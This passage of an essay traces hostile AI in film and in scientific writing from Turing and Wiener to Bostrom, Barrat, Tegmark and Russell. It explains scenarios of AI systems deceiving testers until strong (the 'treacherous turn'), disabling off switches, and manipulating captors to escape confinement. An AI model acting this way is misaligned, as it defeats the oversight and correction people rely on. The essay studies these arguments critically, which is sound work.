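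Smaller studies tend to find friendlier robots. Saffari and colleagues tagged 108 robots from 134 popular films and found that 49 of the 59 in servant or assistant roles (83 per cent) remained loyal. That figure excludes robots built as soldiers, such as the killer in *Terminator 2*. Nearly all the films were in English, and the sample contained little Japanese animation. Oliveira and Yadollahi examined 34 popular films and franchises with social robots and found that the robots tended to be either extremely sociable or violent, with the sociable kind slightly more common. Choosing films with social robots probably favours that result.

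Peiro and colleagues collected synopses of 113 films and used software to group passages with similar vocabulary. One group, which they labelled "antagonist", made up 27 per cent of the text that the software could classify, and another, labelled "support", made up 22 per cent. These are shares of text, so they don't show how many films have a hostile AI. Typical words in the "antagonist" group include "door", "truck" and "pistol", which suggests that the software was largely detecting chase scenes. The "support" group consists mainly of *Star Wars* films and is just as full of battles.

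*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall important decisions by machines in 824 works, including novels and popular science books, and to write alternatives to each decision. People then judged the options for a sample of 51 questions, and approved of the fictional machines' choices only 21.2 per cent of the time. But the model had looked for ethically charged moments, so the figure leaves out the machines' routine, harmless behaviour. The model's recall was also unreliable. Sermanet and colleagues point out that it wrongly gave preserving life on the planet as Skynet's reason for launching its missiles.

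Together, the counts suggest that hostile machines are common on screen but not an overwhelming majority. They fit poorly with the Royal Society's statement that Western stories predominantly show hyper-aggressive machines, unless it refers to the stories that people remember. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* describes more positive portrayals in recent decades, but the share that Stat Significant reports has stayed steady at half.

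### New films and old ones reread

Studios released several expensive AI films in 2025, and three of the best known disappointed at the box office. Slashdot's *Hollywood's AI Bet Isn't Paying Off*, which summarises a *Wired* article, lists *M3GAN 2.0*, *The Final Reckoning* and *Tron: Ares*. Two of these follow *Terminator 2* in setting a sympathetic machine against a hostile one. In *M3GAN 2.0*, the killer doll from the first film helps fight a military robot based on her stolen design, and in *Tron: Ares*, a digital soldier turns against the company that made him because he wants to live. *The Final Reckoning* sold a great many tickets but was extremely expensive to make, so these results do not prove that audiences are tired of the subject.

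*Mercy*, which was released in January 2026 and also did poorly, takes up the first step of the old plot, in which people hand power to a machine. Los Angeles has given capital trials to an AI judge, and a detective who helped create the system must stand trial before it.

Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* followed in February. A dishevelled man walks into a Los Angeles diner and says that he has come from the future to stop an all-powerful AI, and that he has already failed more than a hundred times with different customers. Volk (2026), in *Roguelike-like Good Luck, Have Fun, Don’t Die*, compares this to a video game that the player keeps restarting. Much of the film is about the present. KQED's *Sam Rockwell Amusingly Battles an AI Apocalypse* mentions teachers whose pupils never look up from their phones and a man who abandons real life for a virtual reality headset.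 BFI's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don’t Die* is sympathetic to the film's frustration with companies that present generative AI as inevitable, an idea that conflicts with the time traveller's repeated attempts to change the future.

Some new films leave out the hostile machine. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, which reached reviewers in October 2026, is about Sam Altman and the rise of OpenAI, with Andrew Garfield as Altman. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found it despairing but also exhilarating. AI has also influenced the look of horror films. *Do filmmakers have nightmares about generative AI?* describes a film by Kane Parsons in which creatures have too many eyes or fingers, like the mistakes of early image generators. Parsons says he has no interest in using AI himself.

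Critics have meanwhile returned to the older films. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, introduced a radio discussion in September by claiming that killer-AI films now "feel more real than ever". In its July list, ABC News called *The Terminator* perhaps the leading vision of "a world leading inevitably to AI rule", but the list quotes a 2023 remark by Cameron as recent, so part of the text is probably older. Roberts (2026), in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, by contrast found *Terminator 2* surprisingly hopeful when he saw it again in a cinema, where the audience fell silent as Sarah Connor berated Dyson for his work.

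## How did scientists come to predict the same conflict?

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted in a radio talk that machines would take control, and compared this to what happens in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. The talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. Turing thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

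As with Butler, it is hard to tell how serious Turing was. *Irony with a Point*, a study of his remarks on intelligent machines, notes that he was concerned with intellectuals who would fear for their jobs, so he may have been partly teasing them. He sounded more sober in another talk that year, quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Even if people kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, Turing said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Neither talk explains why a cleverer machine would want control.

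### Wiener's bottle factory and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He described how a machine could cause disaster without wanting anything. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they believed a machine can produce only what people put into it.

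His counterexample was a draughts program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A simple draughts program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces won or lost and the room to move, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to best fit the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

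Wiener accepted that people might always be able, in principle, to work out why a machine did something. He worried that they would work it out too late, because machines act much faster than people think. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, a huge stock of unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

The same could happen in a nuclear war. A machine's builders would have to train it on a war game, because humanity would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it on those. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice national survival. Wiener also used "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He advised checking that a machine's purpose is the one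 "which we really desire" before starting it, if nobody could stop it in time.

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In extracts published in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that was not put into it. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules.

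*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a report for *Fortune* magazine, gives more of Samuel's argument. Samuel said that his program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and that its analysis was unimaginative. He expected programs to rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. Teaching the programs would require people to understand the process better than before, so he argued that people would stay in control.

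Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having a will of their own, which Samuel rightly said these machines lacked. The bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out exactly the intention he gave it. The order to keep producing is a valid "subsidiary intention", so everything Wiener feared is compatible with Samuel's description of where a machine's goals come from.

Samuel's claim about understanding now looks wrong. He had considered machines with brain-like connections, but he put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has built such a copy, but engineers now train neural networks on examples without writing the rules that the networks end up using, and they often cannot say how a network reached its answer.

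Wiener's argument is weaker where he compares machines with slaves. He says that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave has interests before anyone enslaves him, and Wiener does not show that a machine must have any. The comparison is closer to the robot revolt in Čapek's play than to Wiener's own example of the bottle factory.

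Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. Two decades without a disaster were weak evidence against Wiener, because he had warned about fast learning machines in charge of irreversible actions, and few existed in 1981. Overall, Wiener had the better case. He did not think disaster was unavoidable. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said machines might get the upper hand if people failed to take a realistic attitude, and called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

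### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, considered what would happen once machines could design machines. His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", contains an argument that later writers have quoted ever since:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
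2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

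The first three steps are hard to fault, but the fourth needs an assumption about how quickly design gets harder, which Good's definition does not include. Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as capable, and the first design takes a year. If every design takes half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and in theory there is no limit to what the machines achieve in that time. If every design takes a year, capability grows about a thousandfold in a decade. If every design takes twice as long as the last, the tenth successor arrives after 1,023 years.

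The fifth step depends on the machine explaining how to control it, which helps only if people can already trust its answer. Many people who quote Good leave this condition out, as James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI. For example, organism.earth's online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence just before the condition. Barrat says people also tend to omit the paper's opening claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". In 1965 Good recommended building the machine, and thought it more likely than not that someone would do so by 2000.

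Good (1962) was even more cheerful in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and working up through a baby to "the baby Newton and better". People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, "a possible route to world government". Four years later the novel *Colossus*, the source of the 1970 film, told almost the same story as a nightmare.

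By 1970 Good was less relaxed about control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes him explaining why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest good pay for them and choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good wrote that people would therefore have to watch the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

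In 1998 Good reversed his view. Barrat obtained autobiographical notes that Good had written for an award ceremony but never read out. In them, Good suspects that "survival" in his opening sentence should now be "extinction". He thinks that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says that Good went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on scientific questions. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* says that Arthur C. Clarke used Good's name, with Marvin Minsky's, to explain how HAL could think. Another page from Virginia Tech says that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good", but that is a guess. In Clarke's novel, conflicting orders drive HAL to kill, which has more in common with Wiener's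 article than with Good's explosion, because HAL does not design a better version of itself.

### Takeover as destiny

From the late 1980s several scientists wrote for a wider public, and some described the outcome as fixed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he wanted to build them anyway. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would eventually strike, and that only a large and fast-growing culture could hope to survive. "We have very little choice", he wrote, "if our culture is to remain viable." He regarded the machines as humanity's children and was content for them to inherit the world, so he did not predict a war. His argument will persuade only readers who value the survival of human culture above that of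 human beings.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the technological singularity, a point beyond which people cannot foresee events. In his essay *The coming technological singularity* (available from The Decoder), he says that Good missed the most disturbing consequence of his own argument, which is that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also argues that confining the machine would not work. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He has little doubt that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally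 set them free.

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation is so valuable to its owner that a country banning it would only let another country develop it first. But he treated human extinction as one possibility among several, and suggested that people might use computers to increase their own intelligence instead.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted machine rule in *March of the Machines* (1997). He described a 2050 in which machines are in charge and people labour for them, much like the stories in pulp magazines. He argued that people dominate the Earth because they are its most intelligent species, that machines could become more intelligent fairly soon, and that machines would then dominate. This explains human power by intelligence alone and ignores other factors, such as hands, numbers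 and institutions. Warwick also assumes that whoever can dominate will.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was as alarmed as Warwick but did not think disaster was inevitable. His chief fear, set out in the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, 2000), was that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research.

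Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, came closest to predicting an unavoidable war, though the war in *The Artilect War* (2005) is between two groups of people. The Cosmists want to build godlike machines, or artilects, and the Terrans want to stop them because such machines might exterminate humanity. The Terrans would have to strike before the first artilect existed, and the Cosmists would know this and prepare. De Garis thought that war was almost inevitable before the end of the century and that advanced weapons would kill billions. He argued that neither side could compromise, because the Terrans would be defending the survival of the species and the Cosmists what they saw as its highest purpose. But people do compromise on such matters, for instance by delaying a technology or building a limited version of it, and he gives little reason to rule this out.

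| Writer | Prediction | Is it unavoidable? | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines take control | Expected, if machines can think | They soon become cleverer than people |
| Wiener, 1960 | Disaster from a badly chosen purpose | No | Machines act faster than people can correct them |
| Good, 1965 | Intelligence explosion | The explosion is, a takeover is not | Machines design better machines |
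| Good, 1998 | Takeover and probably extinction | Yes | International competition |
| Moravec, 1988 | Machines peacefully replace people | Nearly | Competition and natural disasters |
| Vinge, 1993 | End of the human era | Yes, if technically possible | Competition |
| Warwick, 1997 | Machines rule people | Yes, once they are more intelligent | Intelligence brings dominance |
| Joy, 2000 | Extinction through self-copying technology | No | One accident or attack could spread |
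| De Garis, 2005 | War between people over machines | Almost | Neither side can compromise |

Half of the firmer predictions rest mainly on competition, which was also the reason Butler's professor gave in *Erewhon*. The British writer C. Maxwell Cade applied it to governments in 1966. In the passage Muehlhauser reproduces, Cade argues that a nation led by a superior machine would soon dominate the world, and that this alone guarantees that someone will try to build one. Other nations would then have to hand over control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to those that had. Such competition is a good reason to expect that somebody will build very capable machines, at least while governments cannot agree on limits, but it does not show that the machines would turn against anyone.

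### What science and fiction took from each other

Several of these writers acknowledged a debt to fiction. Turing and Wiener cited Butler, Joy remembered reading Asimov and watching *Star Trek* as a boy, and Vinge wrote novels. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction had noticed his argument, and wrote that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Computing professionals could also read about such stories in the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. In a survey for the magazine, *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, Ascher (1962) valued science fiction less for its forecasts than for its concern with the social and moral side of new technology.

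Fiction often had the idea first. In "The Machine" (1935), which Taylor and Dorin summarise, John W. Campbell imagined a thinking machine whose task is to make better versions of itself, thirty years before Good's paper. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life. Wiener described the same kind of literal-minded machine 13 years later. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) is about a program that seeks to preserve itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death, long before researchers discussed instrumental convergence. None of this proves that the scientists had read these stories, and they may have reached the same ideas independently.

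Research papers rarely mention science fiction openly. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Philipp Jordan, Omar Mubin and colleagues searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, for six terms related to science fiction. They found 175 references in 83 papers, about 1.4 per cent. These papers dealt with design theory, new ways of operating a computer, additions to the human body, robots and AI, and visions of future computing, so most of the references had little to do with a machine revolt. However, the sample represents interface designers better than AI researchers, and a search for terms cannot detect a plot that a scientist absorbed as a child and never cited.

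On this evidence, the scientists took their examples and often their endings from fiction, but most of their reasoning was their own. Wiener did not get his account of how a program adjusts its weights from a novelist, and the steps in Good's argument do not depend on anything Campbell wrote. Fiction borrowed less from the scientists. Kubrick and Clarke used Good's expertise and his name to make HAL believable, but the story of a created being that turns on its makers was much older than computers.

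The two traditions differ most over motive. Eden (2016) reports in *The Singularity Controversy* that nearly all careful accounts of the singularity reject the idea of a robot uprising and see the danger in machines that are indifferent to people. Wiener had already written about such machines in 1960, but the press did not always report the distinction. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper report of his warnings, headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

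## What do Bostrom, Barrat, Tegmark and Russell argue?

Between 2013 and 2019, four popular books introduced many readers to the idea of an indifferent but deadly machine. James Barrat, the film-maker who obtained Good's unread notes, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Life 3.0* in 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019.

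Bostrom, Barrat, Tegmark and Russell all make disaster depend on something that people do or fail to do, though they differ in how much hope they offer. Their books are often summarised as saying that conflict is inevitable. For example, Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a sceptical talk, describes Bostrom as arguing that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". Even this summary depends on assumptions, and it is about the explosion, not a war.

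### Barrat's captive machine

Barrat opens *Our Final Invention* with a thriller-style scenario in which a program that its makers call the Busy Child is rewriting itself on a supercomputer. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 per cent more intelligent, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. At 3 per cent per rewrite, a thousandfold gain takes about 234 rewrites, so Barrat assumes that the last improvement is no harder to find than the first.

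In Barrat's scenario, the makers have cut the machine off from the internet. It cannot achieve its goals if somebody turns it off, so it looks for a way out. Barrat asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. A clever prisoner might offer the mice a recipe for cheese torte, or protection from the cats, who are presumably building a superintelligence too. Once free, the machine could trick people into making microscopic factories that copy themselves and take the planet apart for raw material. Barrat says that if each copy took a minute and a half, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. But reaching 68 billion takes only 36 doublings, or 54 minutes at that rate. The error does little harm to his argument, but it suggests that he included the number mainly for effect.

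Barrat calls extinction "not just possible, but likely" if people do not start preparing very carefully now. The story leaves little room for that condition, because the preparations have already failed when it begins, and the humans "have to lose just once".

Barrat turns interviews into the same kind of story. For his chapter on Good, he drove to Virginia Tech to meet Good's former assistant and an old friend. He describes the hellfire preachers he heard on the radio on the way, and recalls the student who chained a building's doors shut in 2007 and shot dozens of people. In a car park beside a data centre, he read Good's note about human extinction and concluded that he and Good "both believed the intelligence explosion wouldn't end well". The visit produced good evidence that an important scientist had changed his mind, but none about machines, and the preachers and the shooting have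 nothing to do with AI. A reader may still finish the chapter feeling that the case for doom has grown stronger. A textbook that reprints part of Barrat's first chapter includes a question for students about how his language makes the future "feel inevitable and dangerous".

### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Barrat borrows from AI theorists the idea that the Busy Child will try to survive and gather resources. Bostrom (2012) gave reasons to expect this in *The Superintelligent Will*. He first argued that goals and intelligence can vary independently, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This skill can serve any end, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

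Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent might not reject such a goal as pointless, because it could be superb at planning without being moved by moral truths, even if there are any. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan very well. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones engineers will actually produce. On that question, Bostrom claims separately that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. The case for expecting conflict relies heavily on this claim, and he gives much less argument for it than for the thesis.

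His second step is instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal, some intermediate goals will usually help it get there, and Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Even without a survival instinct, a system whose goal is to calculate pi has a reason to avoid destruction, because it can't continue calculating if it is destroyed.

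Bostrom also gives exceptions. A program might accept its own deletion if a copy would carry on its work. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence, and he mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has found a rock to settle on. An agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals may have no resources left to take. So instrumental convergence is a tendency, strongest in an agent with large ambitions and no serious competition.

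The paperclip example combines the two steps. Suppose somebody gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. At first it runs a factory well. Then it acquires steel to make more paperclips, and money, computers and power stations to get more steel. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would mean fewer paperclips. Human bodies also contain atoms that it could use. It never has a reason to stop, because one more paperclip always counts as an improvement. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) mentions a video game, *Universal Paperclips*, that lets players experience this.

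A modest goal does not automatically make a system safe. Bostrom imagines a system that only has to make 32 paperclips. When it has finished, it cannot be certain that it has counted correctly. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure, and each further check halves the remaining doubt, to 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent and so on. The doubt never reaches zero, so if checking has no downside and the system has no better option, it will go on gathering resources for more checks. An obvious answer is to penalise checking, and Bostrom's wording allows for that. The example falls far short of showing that every goal leads to disaster.

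*Superintelligence* adds an argument about speed, which makes Good's intelligence explosion more exact. Bostrom suggests that

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a machine does most of its own design work, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is steady, and if it rises faster, growth slows. Nobody had measured recalcitrance, but Bostrom judged that a takeoff lasting somewhere between minutes and a few years was more likely than one lasting decades.

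The speed of the takeoff matters because the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) calls this claim the first mover thesis. If the takeoff lasts a week, a project six months ahead of its rivals will finish before they start. If it lasts twenty years, rivals can copy the leader's methods and governments have time to step in. A slow takeoff would remove much of the danger of a single machine in control, although other dangers would remain.

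Bostrom also explains why people might not notice the danger in time. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, he imagines decades in which every improvement makes driverless cars and military robots safer, so the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in isolation, find it cooperative and let it out. The AI behaved well while it was weak, but it begins to act on its real goals once it is strong. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn".

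Suppose an AI system's attempt to seize control would have a one in ten chance of success this year and a nine in ten chance a decade from now, and a failed attempt would end in its deletion. Suppose also that success is worth vastly more to the system than anything it could gain by serving people, and that it would lose little by waiting. Waiting then makes its expected gain nine times larger, so its best policy is to be helpful until the odds improve.

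The treacherous turn can happen without a long deception. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by answering questions, earning money and being pleasant. One day it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal more reliably. The treacherous turn makes Bostrom's argument hard to test, since one would expect both a safe system and an unsafe one that can plan ahead to behave well in the laboratory. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they look, though they are not evidence of treachery.

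*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an online map of the argument, gives his conclusion as existential catastrophe being "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself only "a serious possibility". A default outcome is what happens if nobody prevents it, and Bostrom spends much of *Superintelligence* on ways to do that. He compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on people, but adds that "we get to make the first move". The book opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl to raise as a servant before they have learned how to tame one, and Bostrom says nobody knows how it ends.

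An essay in Current Affairs quotes Bostrom's preface, in which he calls many of his own points "probably wrong" and says that he has placed every "possibly" and "might" with care. The essay complains that these qualifiers can protect him from criticism, and that readers can lose sight of them once they are frightened. The second complaint seems right, because a universe full of paperclips is easier to remember than the qualifiers attached to it.

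### Tegmark's twelve futures

*Life 3.0* opens with a fictional takeover in which the AI obeys its makers. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus that excels at designing other AI systems. The team confines Prometheus because it fears the AI will escape, and has it do small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. The profits pay for more computers. Prometheus then makes animated films and designs inventions that the team sells through front companies. Finally, the team launches news channels, wins the public's trust and uses that trust to change politics around the world, until an alliance the team controls takes over from national governments. There is no war, and most people are better off. Tegmark does not reveal what the Omegas intend to do next.

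The tale is a useful correction to the uprising story because only the humans in it are ambitious. Tegmark later considers how Prometheus might break out. In one version, it picks a team member who has recently lost his wife and imitates her well enough to persuade him to help.

He goes on to describe twelve situations in which the world might find itself afterwards.

| Scenario | What happens | Do machines overpower people? |
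|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People and superintelligent machines live in peace and respect each other's property | No |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | It rules them |
| Egalitarian utopia | People share property and receive a guaranteed income, without a superintelligence | No |
| Gatekeeper | An AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little | In that one respect |
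| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people but lets them feel in charge | It guides them secretly |
| Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use its inventions, for good or ill | No, unless it escapes |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | Yes |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | It replaces them gently |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people alive, like animals in a zoo | Yes |
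| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | No |
| Reversion | People go back to a simpler life without advanced technology | No |
| Self-destruction | Humanity destroys itself before anyone builds a superintelligence | No |

Only "conquerors" resembles the uprising story, but in it humanity loses by a method it does not understand, so a resistance would have nothing to fight. In four of the scenarios (libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, gatekeeper and protector god), people live in peace with a superintelligence.

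Tegmark doubts that the peaceful libertarian arrangement would last, because machines might see little reason to respect the property of much weaker people. He is also uneasy about whether futures that depend on intelligent servants would be just. Current Affairs notes with some irritation that he devotes a section to how slave owners justify slavery.

Tegmark does not present the twelve futures as equally likely, so having one conqueror among them does not imply a probability of about 8 per cent. He asks readers which future they would prefer, a question that makes sense only if people still have some choice. Avin advises using books of this kind for their arguments and perspectives, because their predictions tend to do badly.

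### Russell and the coffee robot

Russell blames how engineers define their task. In *If We Succeed*, an essay that covers much of the same ground as his book *Human Compatible*, Russell (2022) describes the usual approach as the "standard model", in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A navigation program, for instance, minimises travel time. AI and Faith quotes his summary from the book: "We build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." This works while the machine is too limited to do much damage, or in a game such as chess, where the rules define winning completely. Elsewhere, Russell argues, people will almost always leave something out of the objective.

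Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Midas gets exactly what he asked for and can no longer eat. Wiener made the same point with the monkey's paw, but Russell emphasises that the mistake may be permanent. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as worrying about the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of using a system more intelligent than the people who wrote its objectives.

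In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives an example that does not require superintelligence. Social media companies design algorithms to maximise the chance that a user clicks on what they show. An algorithm can do this by finding out what the user likes or by changing the user, and Russell says that the algorithms learn to change the user. He also blames them for the resurgence of fascism, with "a helping hand from some humans", which attributes a great deal to one cause.

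Russell's best-known example concerns an off switch. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it should disable its off switch. On a lecture slide, Russell adds that it should use a Taser as well. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, since the robot has no fear of death and would reach the same conclusion if its job were to water the plants.

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, sets out his three principles:

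1. The machine's objective is to achieve what people want.
2. The machine is not sure what they want.
3. It learns what they want by observing their behaviour.

If the owner of such a machine reaches for the off switch, she gives it evidence that it is about to do something she would dislike. In an example from the book, a robot can book a hotel for its owner, and it thinks that the value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth +10 on average. Suppose the robot proposes the booking instead and leaves her free to switch it off. She will do so in the 40 per cent of cases where the value is negative, so those cases count as 0. In the other 60 per cent the average value is +30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18. More generally, if U is the unknown value of an action to the owner,

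E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the average result when she can veto the action, and the right side is the better of acting at once and doing nothing. So a robot that is unsure of U never does worse on average by leaving the switch alone.

This result depends on two conditions. A robot that is already certain gains nothing by waiting, and one that believes its owner often chooses badly may do better by ignoring her. Russell acknowledges the second difficulty. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed that she always acts rationally would conclude that she wanted to lose. People's wishes also conflict and change over time, and a machine might learn to make them easier to satisfy by changing them. Even a perfect design would not stop a criminal from using a worse one, and Russell says he is "less sanguine" about enforcement. In 2022 he expected AI to move back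 from deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability, which would have suited his proposal better, but the leading systems are still based on deep learning.

Russell comes closest to using the disputed word when he writes that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". That claim depends on the standard model, so quoting the two words alone misrepresents his criticism of one design as an unconditional prediction. He regards the model as a mistake that researchers can correct, and he wrote *Human Compatible* to persuade them to do so. In the preface, he says that superintelligence might be the last event in human history and promises to explain "how to make sure that it is not".

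### Indifference instead of hatred

All four writers reject the film version of the danger. Barrat calls it an "anthropomorphic fallacy" to expect a superintelligence to be homicidal like HAL or Skynet. He compares us to mice in a field that a farmer is ploughing. The farmer does not hate the mice, and a superintelligence "won't have to hate us to destroy us". Bostrom warns against attributing human passions to machines. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that show a monster from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though an alien would find her attractive. Tegmark says the real worry is competence, not malevolence, and asks readers to picture an anthill in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric dam. Russell sees "no need to posit some form of emergent consciousness", because people will give the machines their dangerous objectives.

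The difference matters in practice because a machine that hated people would be an enemy to defeat or appease, whereas indifference is a design fault that engineers can in principle correct before they switch the machine on. Films mostly skip this stage, because a story about engineers carefully specifying a machine's goals would have little conflict. However, a system that hides its plans, waits until it is strong and then disables anyone who could stop it will look much like a villain to its victims, whatever its motives.

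The four writers often return to fiction, and Barrat borrows from it the most. He warns that people are at a "huge disadvantage" when they think of a superintelligence as a person, but he also tells them to imagine themselves in its position and says that it "wants its freedom". In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, he cites the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who told him in an interview that people steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet.

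Bostrom ends his account of the researchers who release their AI with "And so we boldly go toward our doom", an echo of *Star Trek*. Tegmark names his machine Prometheus, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, and his scene with the widower recalls how Ava manipulates Caleb in *Ex Machina*. Eden criticizes most films harshly but counts *Ex Machina* and *2001* among the more rational portrayals, so this borrowing may be harmless.

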